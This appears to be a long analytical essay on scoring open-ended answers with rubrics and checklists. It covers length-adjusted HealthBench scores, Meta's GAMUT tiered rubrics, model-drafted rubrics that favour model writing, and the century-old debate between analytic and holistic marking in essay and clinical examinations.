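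So the adjustment separates models that choose their content well from models that merely write a lot, provided the rate is right. But the right rate varies widely, even between sets of medical conversations from the same developer. OpenAI subtracts 3.92 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Hard and only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, a nearly twentyfold difference. Every model in OpenAI's tables scores between 94 and 97 on Consensus, so a longer answer has much less room to raise the score there than on Hard.

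Applying one benchmark's length adjustment to another can change whether a model appears to have improved. *MeditronFO* fine-tuned Apertus-70B-Instruct on medical material, which raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points and made its answers 1,810 characters longer. The paper then subtracted 1.47 points per 500 characters of added length, which cut the gain to 4.6. But 1.47 is OpenAI's rate for HealthBench Professional, and the paper used the original HealthBench. OpenAI's rate for the original would subtract 10.8 points, turning the gain into a loss of 0.8. On HealthBench Hard, the published gain of 6.0 would also become a small loss at the rate of 3.92.

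The medical training may still have helped. OpenAI estimated its rates from its own models, whereas *MeditronFO* tested a different family and used Gemma-4-31B as the judge. A lenient judge might give more credit for passing mentions, so extra length would raise scores more than it would under a strict judge. The right rate for Apertus with this judge could be 1.47, 2.99 or something else, and the only way to find out is to run the model at several lengths. Until somebody does, the improvement could be anything from 10 points to none.

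Some developers leave the length adjustment out of their main results. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model trained partly with rubric-based rewards, gives unadjusted scores in its main tables and adjusted ones in an appendix. Among the eight models compared without extended reasoning, KMed-31B has the highest unadjusted score on HealthBench Hard, 41.87, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 38.59. At OpenAI's rate for that benchmark, the adjustment would erase this lead if KMed-31B's answers were about 420 characters longer than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

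Once a length penalty is public, developers can also tailor their systems' answers to it. *MDIA* (2026) instructs its clinical question-answering system, in which several AI agents work together, to keep answers within 3,000 characters because HealthBench Professional penalises length. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. The shorter answers should have reduced the penalty by about 4.7 points. If both scores include the penalty, as they seem to, the system lost about 3.6 points on rubric criteria, leaving a net gain of one point. Whether users are better off depends on whether they would have missed what was cut. OpenAI, by contrast, doesn't tell its models about the penalty in their prompts.

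A rate in characters also transfers poorly between languages. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark is in Chinese, which needs far fewer characters than English to convey the same thing. In the RAGTIME collection, the average English news article has 3,100 characters and the average Chinese one 849, though they contain similar numbers of tokens, the units of text that language models process. OpenAI's threshold of 2,000 characters would therefore allow much more content in a Chinese answer than in an English one.

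Even within one language and one benchmark, the same length penalty rate applies to very different requests. A doctor who asks for the maximum dose of a drug wants a line or two. A doctor who asks for a full discharge letter may need 4,000 characters, and the letter loses 5.9 points even if the doctor asked for every paragraph. TREC's old formula handled this better because its length allowance grew with the number of nuggets in the answer. With a fixed threshold, comparisons between models are still fairly safe, since every model has to write the same letter and loses about the same number of points for length, but comparisons between kinds of request are unreliable. A developer who saw lower adjusted scores for letters than for doses might conclude that the model was bad at letters, when the letters were simply longer.

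## Good answers the list did not foresee

Answer A's remark about paracetamol gets no credit under any of these scoring rules. One missing point hardly matters, but if the points that lists leave out have something in common, a whole kind of good answer will score badly. The usual worry is that lists contain what most people, sources or models would say, so a conventional answer scores higher than an equally good but less conventional one.

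### How a list can favour the conventional answer

This could come about in four ways, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

An unlisted point earns nothing, however good it is, because only listed points count toward the score. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how much a typical list leaves out. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions that each follow-up would have to meet. A model turned the conditions into rubrics, and the scientists edited them before seeing any AI-written attempt. Each paper's author then read three follow-ups by AI agents, without knowing which agent had written which. Lee and colleagues split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric had an item on each.

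The rubrics covered all 41 judgements about whether a follow-up had met its goal and 125 of the 133 major weaknesses, but only 55 of the 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact. When a rubric covered one of these 73 criticisms, the automatic judge agreed with the scientist only 64% of the time, so rubric and judge together reproduced 35 of them. One scientist wrote of the papers, "They do not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings," a fault that would be hard to catch with a list item.

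These unforeseen features are faults, though, not merits. None of the 135 papers in the full benchmark met all the scientists' conditions, so they probably had few merits that were missing from the rubrics.

Weights based on votes, such as pyramid weights, can discount a point that only a few assessors recognise, such as the need to take off rings. This follows from how the weights are calculated. Lin and Demner-Fushman measured how votes change the ranking of systems, but not whether the points with few votes were good.

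Lists that come from pooled answers or common sources may just repeat what is common. AutoNuggetizer, for instance, can work only from passages that the systems found. In the one relevant measurement, from *DoGMaTiQ*, the most repeated facts were a poor match for human-written lists. That is partly reassuring, but a program that selects facts by frequency will still favour the repeated ones.

Finally, a model that writes the list may include the points models usually make, so a good human answer could score lower than a worse one from a model. There is decent evidence for parts of this argument. Models' answers overlap with one another more than experts' answers do, and ten submissions in *DoGMaTiQ* got inflated scores when the rubric came from the same model that had helped to produce them. Neither finding shows a good human answer losing to a worse one from a model.

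Reviewers can favour convention too, so replacing the list with an overall judgement wouldn't necessarily help. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, cite earlier work in which human reviewers of journal articles resisted heterodox findings and AI reviewers failed to recognise or reward novelty.

### Lists with alternatives

Part of the trouble is that a simple list requires each point separately, while many questions have more acceptable answers than anyone needs. The burn list, for example, requires cling film, although a clean, non-stick dressing would do as well.

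*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, which Meta published in August 2026, builds such alternatives into the rubric. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions that a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as what technique gives a pastry its layers. The rubric first describes a good answer using five types of item, and fixed rules then convert each item into separate checks for the judge.

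| Item type | What it describes | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One fact, such as what the object is | One check |
| Strict list | A set in which every item is necessary, such as a dish's core ingredients | One check per item |
| Flexible list | A pool of valid options, of which an answer needs only some | One or two checks of the form "mention at least N of the following", plus extra credit for more |
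| Process | Steps whose order matters | One check per step, plus one or two on the order |
| Relationship | A connection or contrast between things | One check for naming the related thing, plus one for each aspect of the connection |

A list or process can also have a "meta-insight", a pattern that no single item captures, and this becomes one check. For example, if cooks make a dish with various red meats, the meats form a flexible list, and the meta-insight is that the dish nearly always contains some red meat.

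Every item belongs to one of three tiers: Answer-Critical items, which a correct answer must contain; Valuable items, which clearly improve it; and Context items, which are helpful background. Most checks stay in their item's tier, but optional steps and extra credit go one tier lower. For extra credit, a flexible list of up to seven options gets one check per option. A longer list gets a few higher thresholds instead, such as "at least five" and "all twelve", because a dozen minor checks would outweigh the other checks. Context has no tier below it, so flexible lists in that tier always use thresholds.

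The judge then marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with those four verdicts, the score for a tier is

tier score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

Suppose a tier has six checks, and an answer meets four, partly meets one and misses one. It scores (4 + 0.5)/6, or 0.75. If the answer contradicts the last point instead of leaving it out, it scores (4 + 0.5 − 2)/(4 + 1 + 2), or 0.36. The contradiction subtracts two points and counts as two checks in the denominator.

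The final score is 0.6 times the Answer-Critical score, plus 0.3 times the Valuable score, plus 0.1 times the Context score. If a question has no checks in a tier, the other tiers share its weight. The average rubric has 5.9 Answer-Critical checks, 5.8 Valuable and 3.5 Context, so one Answer-Critical check counts about twice as much as a Valuable one and three and a half times as much as a Context one.

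The penalty for contradictions can change how models rank. Qwen3-VL 235B met 39.4% of the checks and GPT-4o met 29.7%, yet GPT-4o scored slightly higher (34.2% against 33.0%) because its answers contradicted far fewer checks.

### What GAMUT found

The best of the 14 models that Meta tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%, so its score is not the share of points it covered. Gemini fully met 55.2% of the checks, partly met 11.5%, missed 29.2% and contradicted 4.1%. Omission was the main failure for every model. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 11B, missed 68.3% of the checks. No model contradicted more than 11.5%.

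Some of these omissions occur because the model does not recognise the object in the photograph. When Meta rewrote the questions to name the object, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%, and most of the other models gained between 10 and 20 points.

Meta's researchers also counted the types of item in the rubrics and found that 98% of the questions had at least one item that wasn't an isolated fact. They conclude that a flat list of separately required points would be wrong for all of these questions. That goes too far, because a strict list can be broken into separately required points. The better figure is the 86% of questions with a flexible list, where a flat rubric would have required particular items from a pool of equally good ones. Both figures also depend on which questions were chosen. Meta asked for ones that need several paragraphs to answer, and shorter everyday questions may need less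 structure.

The more important claim, that structured rubrics measure completeness better than flat ones, has little evidence behind it. The researchers point out that newer and larger models score higher, as one would expect, but a flat list would probably rank the models in much the same order. A direct test would be to score the same answers with both kinds of rubric and check which scores agreed better with the judgments of informed readers.

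### What flexible lists leave unsolved

A question might ask which dishes use a certain ingredient. Its rubric has one Answer-Critical flexible list of seven dishes, and an answer must name at least two. The list becomes one Answer-Critical check and seven Valuable ones. An answer that names two listed dishes and five equally good unlisted ones passes the Answer-Critical check and gets 2/7 of the Valuable tier. If the rubric has no other checks, and the two tiers share the missing Context weight in proportion, the answer scores about 0.76. It would have scored 0.29 on a flat list of seven required dishes.

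That is a big improvement, but an answer that names seven good dishes, none of them on the list, still scores zero. According to Meta's paper, naming a dish outside the list "neither helps nor hurts". The instructions for writing rubrics forbid "etc." because the judge needs every acceptable option spelled out.

The extra credit also suits some questions better than others. A reader who wants ideas for dinner may well prefer seven dishes to two, but someone with a burned hand needs only one covering. If the burn list had a flexible item with cling film, a clean plastic bag and a non-stick dressing, an answer that recommended only cling film would pass the threshold but fail two of the three lower-tier checks.

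Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the rubrics, served as the main judge and came first. To check its judging, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same answers. It put all 14 models in the same order, with every score within 1.8 points of Gemini's, and neither model favoured its own answers. But both judges used the rubrics Gemini had drafted. If Gemini tends to leave the same points out of both its answers and its rubrics, its answers will look more complete than they are, whichever model judges them. The main results include no comparison with rubrics drafted by another model, so the test of self-preference covers only the judging, not the rubric writing.

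As precautions, Meta had Gemini research each question a second time from scratch to fill gaps, and a small in-house team revised the rubrics in two rounds. Still, the team started from Gemini's drafts, which may have anchored its revisions. Gemini's instructions were also to prefer authoritative sources such as Wikipedia, which is sensible for accuracy but favours well-known facts. Gemini may have scored highest simply because it has broader knowledge. Having Claude Opus 4.8, which trails it by 5.6 points, draft new rubrics for a few hundred of the questions would show whether Gemini's lead depends on which model drafts the rubrics.

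### Points that a good writer leaves out

An answer can also lose marks against a list for omitting something true and important that belongs elsewhere. Li, Jin and colleagues give an example from academic writing in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), another paper from Meta. They took published computer-science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had a model write the missing section from the rest of the paper. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

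Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that in early tests without a length instruction, the models' sections were two or three times as long as the originals. In the main task, the writers had to stay within about 15% of the original word count.

When judges had to say whether the expert's section or the model's was better, they chose the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and judge. Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 write instructions for generating a rubric for each paper, and judges scored both sections against that rubric. The model's section scored higher than the expert's every time.

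These early rubrics were long lists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A section could score well by restating all of them, which produced what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper". Experts deliberately leave most of this out of an introduction because readers will find it in later sections, but each omission counted as a failure under these rubrics.

This result comes closest to showing that a list written by a model favours a model's answer over an expert's, but Li and colleagues assumed that the published section was better and didn't have independent readers confirm it. If some of the models' sections were better, the rubrics scored those correctly. The explanation about mini-papers makes it less likely that this accounts for the whole result, but it doesn't show how many of the verdicts were wrong.

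Li and colleagues used the experts' sections to repair the rubrics. A model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for generating rubrics, looking for changes that raised the experts' scores relative to those of model-written sections "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". In the first trial, which used 52 sections from 13 papers, the experts went from 4.2 points behind on the held-out papers to more than two points ahead. This was mostly because the model's average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The revised rubrics put less emphasis on breadth and more on selection, concision and keeping to the section's purpose.

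The new rubrics were designed to score experts above machines, so the experts' lead isn't evidence that the rubrics measure quality. Rewarding any consistent difference between human and machine prose would have produced that lead, even a difference that no reader cares about. A blind comparison gives better evidence. Li and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to score well on the revised rubrics, then compared the sections it wrote for their own papers with those written by the untrained version. They preferred the trained model's sections by 16 to 2. These are only eighteen judgements, all made by the researchers themselves, but they suggest that the rubrics reward something readers value.

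The method also produced rubrics for two other kinds of writing, with human work set at 10. The best frontier model scored 6.8 at continuing stories and 8.9 at writing sections of Wikipedia articles. Encyclopedia articles have a more fixed form than stories, so one would expect this gap if models are strongest at conventional writing. But the two tasks used different rubrics, so the comparison is only suggestive.

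### Spelling, creativity and agreement

A study of Korean school essays shows that rubrics can also favour conventional writing because formal features are much easier to mark than original ones. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed marks for 6 essays by students and 24 by four older models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) instructed to write at elementary, middle or high-school level. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The criteria were general, not key points for a particular question, so the study bears on completeness lists only indirectly.

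The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' 53.4. Spelling and a suitable level of formality together accounted for 8.2 points of the 18.4-point gap. The models received the maximum mark for spelling in all 72 cases and for formality in 70 of 72. On organisation, the students averaged 5.4 out of 10 and the four models between 8.1 and 9.9.

Students did better on creativity. They averaged 4.4 points for creative content, compared with 0.6 to 2.8 for the models, and tied with Qwen2 for first place in creative expression. They also led on natural Korean phrasing.

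Without the two formal criteria, the models would still have led the students by about 10 points, and they were ahead on content as a whole, so spelling alone does not explain the students' lower scores. The gap was 24.8 points at elementary level but only 8.6 at high-school level, so part of it probably arose because the models wrote better than the children they were supposed to imitate. Park and Han caution that there were only two student essays at each level.

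The weights mattered. Half the points were for expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the national framework the readers based their rubric on. The readers had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each essay while marking it. Their opinions of machine writing could have raised or lowered the marks.

The readers' low agreement about creativity matters more for key-point rubrics. Park and Han measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from the essays rather than from the readers or chance. For a single reader, it was 0.61 for the total mark, 0.19 for creative content and 0.09 for natural phrasing. The students' lead on those two criteria is therefore uncertain, and one reader's mark for creative content mostly reflects the reader or chance.

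### Why convention often deserves the points

Much conventional advice is conventional because it is right. First-aid instructors all recommend running water for a burn because it works, while toothpaste is a more original suggestion that makes the burn worse. A judge that gave credit for unlisted advice would have to know that toothpaste is a bad idea, because nobody has checked the unlisted points in advance. Somebody has usually checked the listed ones, and 94% of GAMUT's checks cite a web page that supports them.

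Convention can also be useful in itself. A doctor reading a discharge letter looks for the medication changes and follow-up appointments in the usual places, and a letter that leaves them out is bad, even if it is imaginative.

How far this answers the objection depends on how often an unlisted point is both correct and important. Correct ones seem to be common. For every four answers, the models in the breast-cancer study made roughly three supported points that none of the experts had mentioned, but it is unknown whether a reader needed any of them.

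The defence of a fixed list is strongest where mistakes are dangerous and the evidence is settled. It is weak for GAMUT's dishes, because an eighth dish is no riskier than the other seven. In the academic papers, the rubrics rewarded covering everything, which isn't even the convention experts follow.

### A line for other valid points

Human examiners can often reward a good point that the marking scheme doesn't mention. A key-point rubric can allow for this with an extra line such as "makes another valid and useful point".

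Suppose the first-aid instructor adds that line to the five-point list. The comparison then depends on whether the judge counts the paracetamol, which is debatable. Answer B has no further valid advice, so it scores four out of six, or 0.67. If the judge accepts the paracetamol, answer A also scores 0.67 and the two tie. If the judge thinks it is too obvious to count, A scores three out of six, or 0.5, and B wins.

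Treating the line as a bonus, counted in the denominator only when an answer earns it, would be fairer to B. B would keep its original 0.8, and A would get 4/6 if the judge accepted the paracetamol and 3/5 if not. The judge's opinion would then change A's score by 0.07 instead of 0.17. Limiting the line to one point also helps, because otherwise a long answer could collect credit for every correct remark, and the scoring would again reward length.

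Under any limit or bonus rule, the judge still has to decide what is valid and useful without a list. The Korean marks for creative content are the closest available guide to how reliably people do this. Averaging over more readers improves reliability, and the standard Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. From 0.185 for one reader, it predicts 0.405 for three, which is what Park and Han report. Reaching 0.8 would take about 18 readers. Judging whether a remark about paracetamol is valid is surely easier than judging whether an essay is creative, so 18 is probably too pessimistic. But one judge, human or model, is unlikely to be enough for an open-ended line that carries much weight.

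The harm done by a line that judges apply unreliably also depends on how the rubric combines its items. In an average over fifteen points, such a line does little harm, but under an all-or-nothing rule it can overturn everything else. Lee and colleagues had two model judges grade the same 52 submissions four times, under a rule that a submission had to pass every relevant item. Claude Opus 5.5 rated individual items on the scientists' rubrics more consistently, giving the same rating all four times in 94.9% of cases, compared with 89.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet its overall grade stayed the same for only 57.7% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Its ratings changed less often, but the changes seem to have fallen more often on the items that decided the grade.

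### Revising the list after reading answers

The alternative is to add good unforeseen points to the list. TREC's assessors did this when they read the pooled answers before finalising their nuggets. Lee and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses scientists noticed after reading the AI-written papers could become new rubric items.

A revised list, unlike an open-ended line, gives the judge something definite to look for, so agreement on individual verdicts needn't suffer. But some criticisms don't turn into good items. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it motivated the new method. The rubric already had two items on this, and the judge confidently passed both because the paper compared its method with several others, which wasn't what the scientist was asking for.

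The main drawback of revising a rubric is that old published scores are no longer comparable with new ones, so every earlier answer has to be marked again. Li and colleagues' three rounds of rubrics for academic papers give an idea of how much scores can change. The first round targeted the weaknesses of Qwen3.5-27B, and the next two targeted whatever weaknesses remained after training. GPT-5.6 then judged the same writers with all three. The table gives the scores of the nine models that had no training on these rubrics, on a scale where the experts' sections are set at 10.

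| Writer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.9 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 4B | 7.4 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

No model matched the experts in rounds 1 and 3, but seven of the nine beat them in round 2, when Muse Spark rose from second-last to second. Kendall's tau between the rankings in rounds 1 and 2 is 0.33, meaning a third of the pairs of models switched order. Between rounds 1 and 3, it is 0.75.

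An ordinary revision would probably change less, because Li and colleagues aimed each new round at faults the previous ones had missed. To deal with the instability, they gave each writer its lowest score from the three rounds, so that a writer couldn't do well by satisfying only one version. This is a cautious choice for a leaderboard, but it requires keeping the old rubrics and marking every answer three times. That mostly means more computing time if the judge is a model, but a panel of physicians or lawyers would have to read everything again.

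## Checklists compared with overall judgement in essay and clinical examinations

Answer B makes more of the listed points than answer A, but a burns nurse would probably prefer A, because B tells the reader to prick the blisters. Examiners have dealt with conflicts like this for about a century. They can mark separate features of a candidate's work and add up the marks (analytic scoring), or give the whole work a single mark (holistic scoring). Researchers have compared the two many times, and the results favour neither method as clearly as its supporters suggest.

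### Marking essays

Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, trace the early comparisons to Britain. Around 1934, ten experienced teachers marked 75 school essays by general impression and another 75 of similar quality analytically, on six criteria ranging from ideas to handwriting. The impression marks were more spread out and less lenient. A few years later, B. M. D. Cast found that analytic marking separated candidates slightly better. But each of Cast's twelve teachers used their own customary method, so the difference may have come from the teachers.

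Stephen Wiseman, who ran the English examination for eleven-year-olds in Devon, preferred marking by overall impression. Four teachers read each essay quickly, and the examiners averaged the four marks. Wiseman wrote in 1949 that under analytic marking, the essay that was obviously best often did not get the highest mark.

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, studied why readers disagree. They had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale, with no common standard. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. In a group this large, a few unusual readers can spread a paper's grades across the scale, so the median correlation between readers,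 0.31, is more informative. At that level, one reader's grades typically accounted for about a tenth of the variation in another's.

More than half the variation in grades was random or peculiar to individual readers. Most of the systematic differences came from five "schools of thought", which, according to Haswell and Elliot, emphasised ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. Averaging several readers' grades removes much of the random variation. If two readers correlate at 0.31, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.64 for the average of four readers and 0.90 for twenty. But averaging can't determine which school is right. If most readers on a panel care about mechanics, their average will be a stable score that mostly reflects mechanics.

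These readers had no training because the researchers wanted to see how people grade when left alone. Diederich had already described one remedy in the 1940s, while working on examinations at the University of Chicago. Readers there first marked the same four or five papers and compared results. Two readers then marked each essay independently, and if their marks differed too much, they reread it together and agreed on a compromise. Diederich expected only one paper in ten or twelve to need rereading once readers had settled on common standards.

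Trained holistic scoring became popular in the United States partly because it was fast. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) describes an examination in which about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay and 145 readers marked them all in the following week. The reported score was the sum of two readings, so each reader averaged about 1,100 readings, too many to fill in a fifteen-item checklist for each essay.

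The 1961 study also encouraged analytic scoring. Diederich turned its five factors into a scale for classroom teachers, with separate marks for qualities such as ideas, wording and spelling, and the scale became one of the most widely used ways of marking student writing. Haswell and Elliot nevertheless read the same data as support for holistic scoring, because the agreement that the five factors did not explain seemed to come from a single general sense of merit.

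A writer's performance also varies from one essay to the next, and no marking method can fix that. In a 1960 study, 55 students each wrote eight essays, and 71% showed evidence of doing better on some than on others. Douglas Finlayson estimated that three examiners marking one essay per child would give an overall reliability of 0.79, and that a second essay would raise it to 0.88.

### Can fixed criteria capture quality?

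Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic and accompanied by examples or training, but that they don't make judgements valid by themselves. Reddy and Andrade, in *A review of rubric use in higher education* (2010), similarly found that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, but called for more attention to validity. These findings are unsurprising, since markers who share a rubric look at the same features, whether or not they are the right ones.

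Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes a more radical objection. Sadler considers "divergent" tasks, such as essays, designs and client interviews, where very different pieces of work can be equally good. Sadler argues that even if examiners made no mistakes, many pieces would get one grade under fixed criteria and another under holistic judgement, because the criteria often omit special characteristics that an examiner making a good holistic judgement would notice.

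If that is right, better-worded criteria and more careful examiners won't remove the difference between holistic and analytic grades. But the difference doesn't show which grade is more accurate. Sadler says that there is no objective, independent way to validate teachers' judgements of quality, so it is equally hard to prove that the holistic grade is right or that the analytic one is wrong.

Sadler also exempts from the objection tasks whose criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a procedure judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. The burn question is close to this kind, because an answer that gives all the right steps clearly and nothing harmful has few other ways to be good. A literature review can be good in many other ways, so Sadler's objection applies much more strongly to rubrics for long research reports than to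 those for first aid.

Some evidence suggests that experienced markers work as Sadler describes. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked twelve lecturers to think aloud while grading two assignments. The lecturers judged holistically. Many ignored the written criteria, and those who used them mostly did so afterwards, to refine, check or justify a grade. A completed marking grid may therefore add little to the overall impression, because the marker has filled in the boxes to fit it. *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2016) concludes that university assessment decisions are so complex and intuitive that variation is inevitable.

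None of this shows that unaided judgement is better. The 53 readers of 1961 used unaided judgement, and their median correlation was 0.31.

Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, reply that several critics rely on anecdotes or personal experience. They also found that critics often assume rubrics are used only for high-stakes tests or final grades, although teachers use them for feedback as well. They reasonably ask researchers to test the supposed limitations empirically. One limitation has since had something close to a test, when scientists reading AI-written follow-ups to their own papers noticed faults that their rubrics didn't cover.

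### Mark schemes and standardisation

In Britain, the examiner's instructions are called a mark scheme. A points-based scheme lists points that earn one mark each, often up to a maximum lower than the number of points listed. If the burn question were worth three marks, both answers would get full marks, because A makes three of the five points and B's fourth point would earn no extra mark.

A levels-based scheme describes several standards of answer. The examiner picks the description that fits best and then chooses a mark within that level. Suppose the top level required safe advice on immediate care and on when to see a doctor, the middle level allowed omissions, and the bottom level was for dangerous advice. Answer A would be in the middle level and Answer B in the bottom one. Levels-based schemes often also include "indicative content", which is material that candidates might use but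 don't have to.

Both types commonly include an instruction to credit any valid response, much like a rubric line for other valid points. Exam boards have a procedure for deciding what is valid. Senior examiners try the scheme on real scripts and amend it before the main marking begins. The other examiners then practise on scripts with agreed marks, a process called standardisation. During live marking, they can refer unusual answers to a team leader, and the board may mix in more scripts with agreed marks to identify examiners who have become stricter or more lenient.

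The standard for qualifying as a marker can be modest. On a six-point essay scale, a trainee may need to match the agreed mark on only 25 of 50 scripts, with no more than two marks off by more than a point.

Standardisation also works much better in some subjects than in others. In 2018 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, estimated the probability that a candidate would get the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would have produced. It ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Levels-based marking can't be blamed for the whole difference, since mathematics questions usually have a correct answer and it's doubtful whether any scheme could make an essay on a novel equally easy to mark. But the lower figure came from trained examiners marking a taught syllabus, which suggests how much disagreement to expect on open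 questions without either.

Even a detailed marking scheme can omit the most important decision. Because of such an omission, three Thai bar examiners gave the same essay scores of 1, 7 and 8.

Language models also benefit from something like standardisation. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. The model agreed with the graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions. Adding five graded answers to its instructions raised this to 80.7%, as 54 decisions changed to match the graders' and 32 changed to differ from them. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, had reached 86.8% in earlier work after training on graded answers from the same examination. Some of its advantage may come from learning the graders' habits, including bad ones. Still, a general-purpose model given the same list of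 points doesn't automatically learn how a particular set of examiners applies it.

Mark schemes also usually specify what the candidate must say about a topic, whereas a checklist may only name the topic. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional writing tasks, shows how much this can matter. For each task, experts designed or validated a checklist of what the document should contain, such as a lawsuit's filing date and the remedy sought. The researchers compared what a model wrote under each heading with what an expert had written. Models produced something for more than 67% of the required headings, but the best of the eleven had an average F1 score (which balances precision and recall) of only 26.8%. On summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, covering more headings was associated with lower scores.

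The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison was strict. To count towards recall, a model's entry had to contain everything in the expert's. To count towards precision, it couldn't contain anything the expert's lacked, so a correct extra detail would lower precision. Even so, a judge who has only the criterion "gives the filing date" can't tell whether the date is right, whereas one who has "gives the filing date as 20 April 2020" can.

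### Clinical examinations

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall judgement in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through stations, each with a short task such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner, or sometimes the actor, uses a checklist to record what the candidate did. Examiners can also give global ratings, which are overall judgements of the candidate's performance.

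The usual argument against checklists goes back to a 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues. Clinical clerks (medical students on placements), family-practice residents and experienced family physicians each interviewed two actors playing psychiatric patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. One explanation is that an experienced doctor can reach a diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions, while a student works through everything on the list. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues followed this up by studying videotapes of 14 people from each group, because designers of these examinations hadn't traditionally considered levels of expertise.

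In a surgical examination, Regehr and colleagues also found that experts' global ratings were more consistent between stations than checklist scores, and agreed better with candidates' level of training and with separate evaluations of the outcome of their operations. Giving the experts a checklist as well didn't improve their global ratings.

But the finding that checklists miss growing expertise may not generalise. Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that this finding rests mainly on two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from three examinations of internal-medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At 13 stations, checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training. The earlier pattern, in which ratings rose but checklist scores didn't, appeared at only one station.

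Both results may be right, because Wood and Pugh's most senior candidates were still in training, while the doctors who did badly on the checklists in 1999 had finished theirs. Checklists might measure trainees' progress well as they learn to do everything on the list, but penalise experienced doctors who have learned what they can skip. Testing this would take an examination with many stations and both groups of candidates.

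Pooled results from 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks that used both instruments also make checklists look better than their reputation. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.76. Their average reliabilities were:

| | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between examiners | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Consistency between items | 0.92 | 0.66 |

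Examiners agreed about equally well with either instrument, so reliability between examiners isn't a good reason to choose a checklist. Global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next, which matters if the aim is to measure a candidate's general ability. Their high consistency between items could mean that the items measure one underlying skill, or that an examiner who likes a candidate gives high ratings for everything. Only four studies contributed to the checklist figure in the last row, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.84.

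The form of the checklist also matters. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound, and both the checklist and the overall rating distinguished levels of expertise. The checklist was more reliable, possibly because it scored each item on a five-point scale rather than as done or not done.

### Shorter lists with more important items

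A checklist can also reward pointless thoroughness, because medical students can learn a standard set of questions and ask them all without a diagnosis in mind. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) tried keeping only the items that help a doctor choose between competing diagnoses. Faculty from four medical schools wrote six cases with checklists of about 20 items each, and four clinicians picked out the discriminating items. The researchers then compared the scores of 155 final-year students on the long and short versions.

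| | Long checklist | Short checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the actors who filled it in (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well items separated strong from weak students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Reliability across cases | 0.504 | 0.533 |

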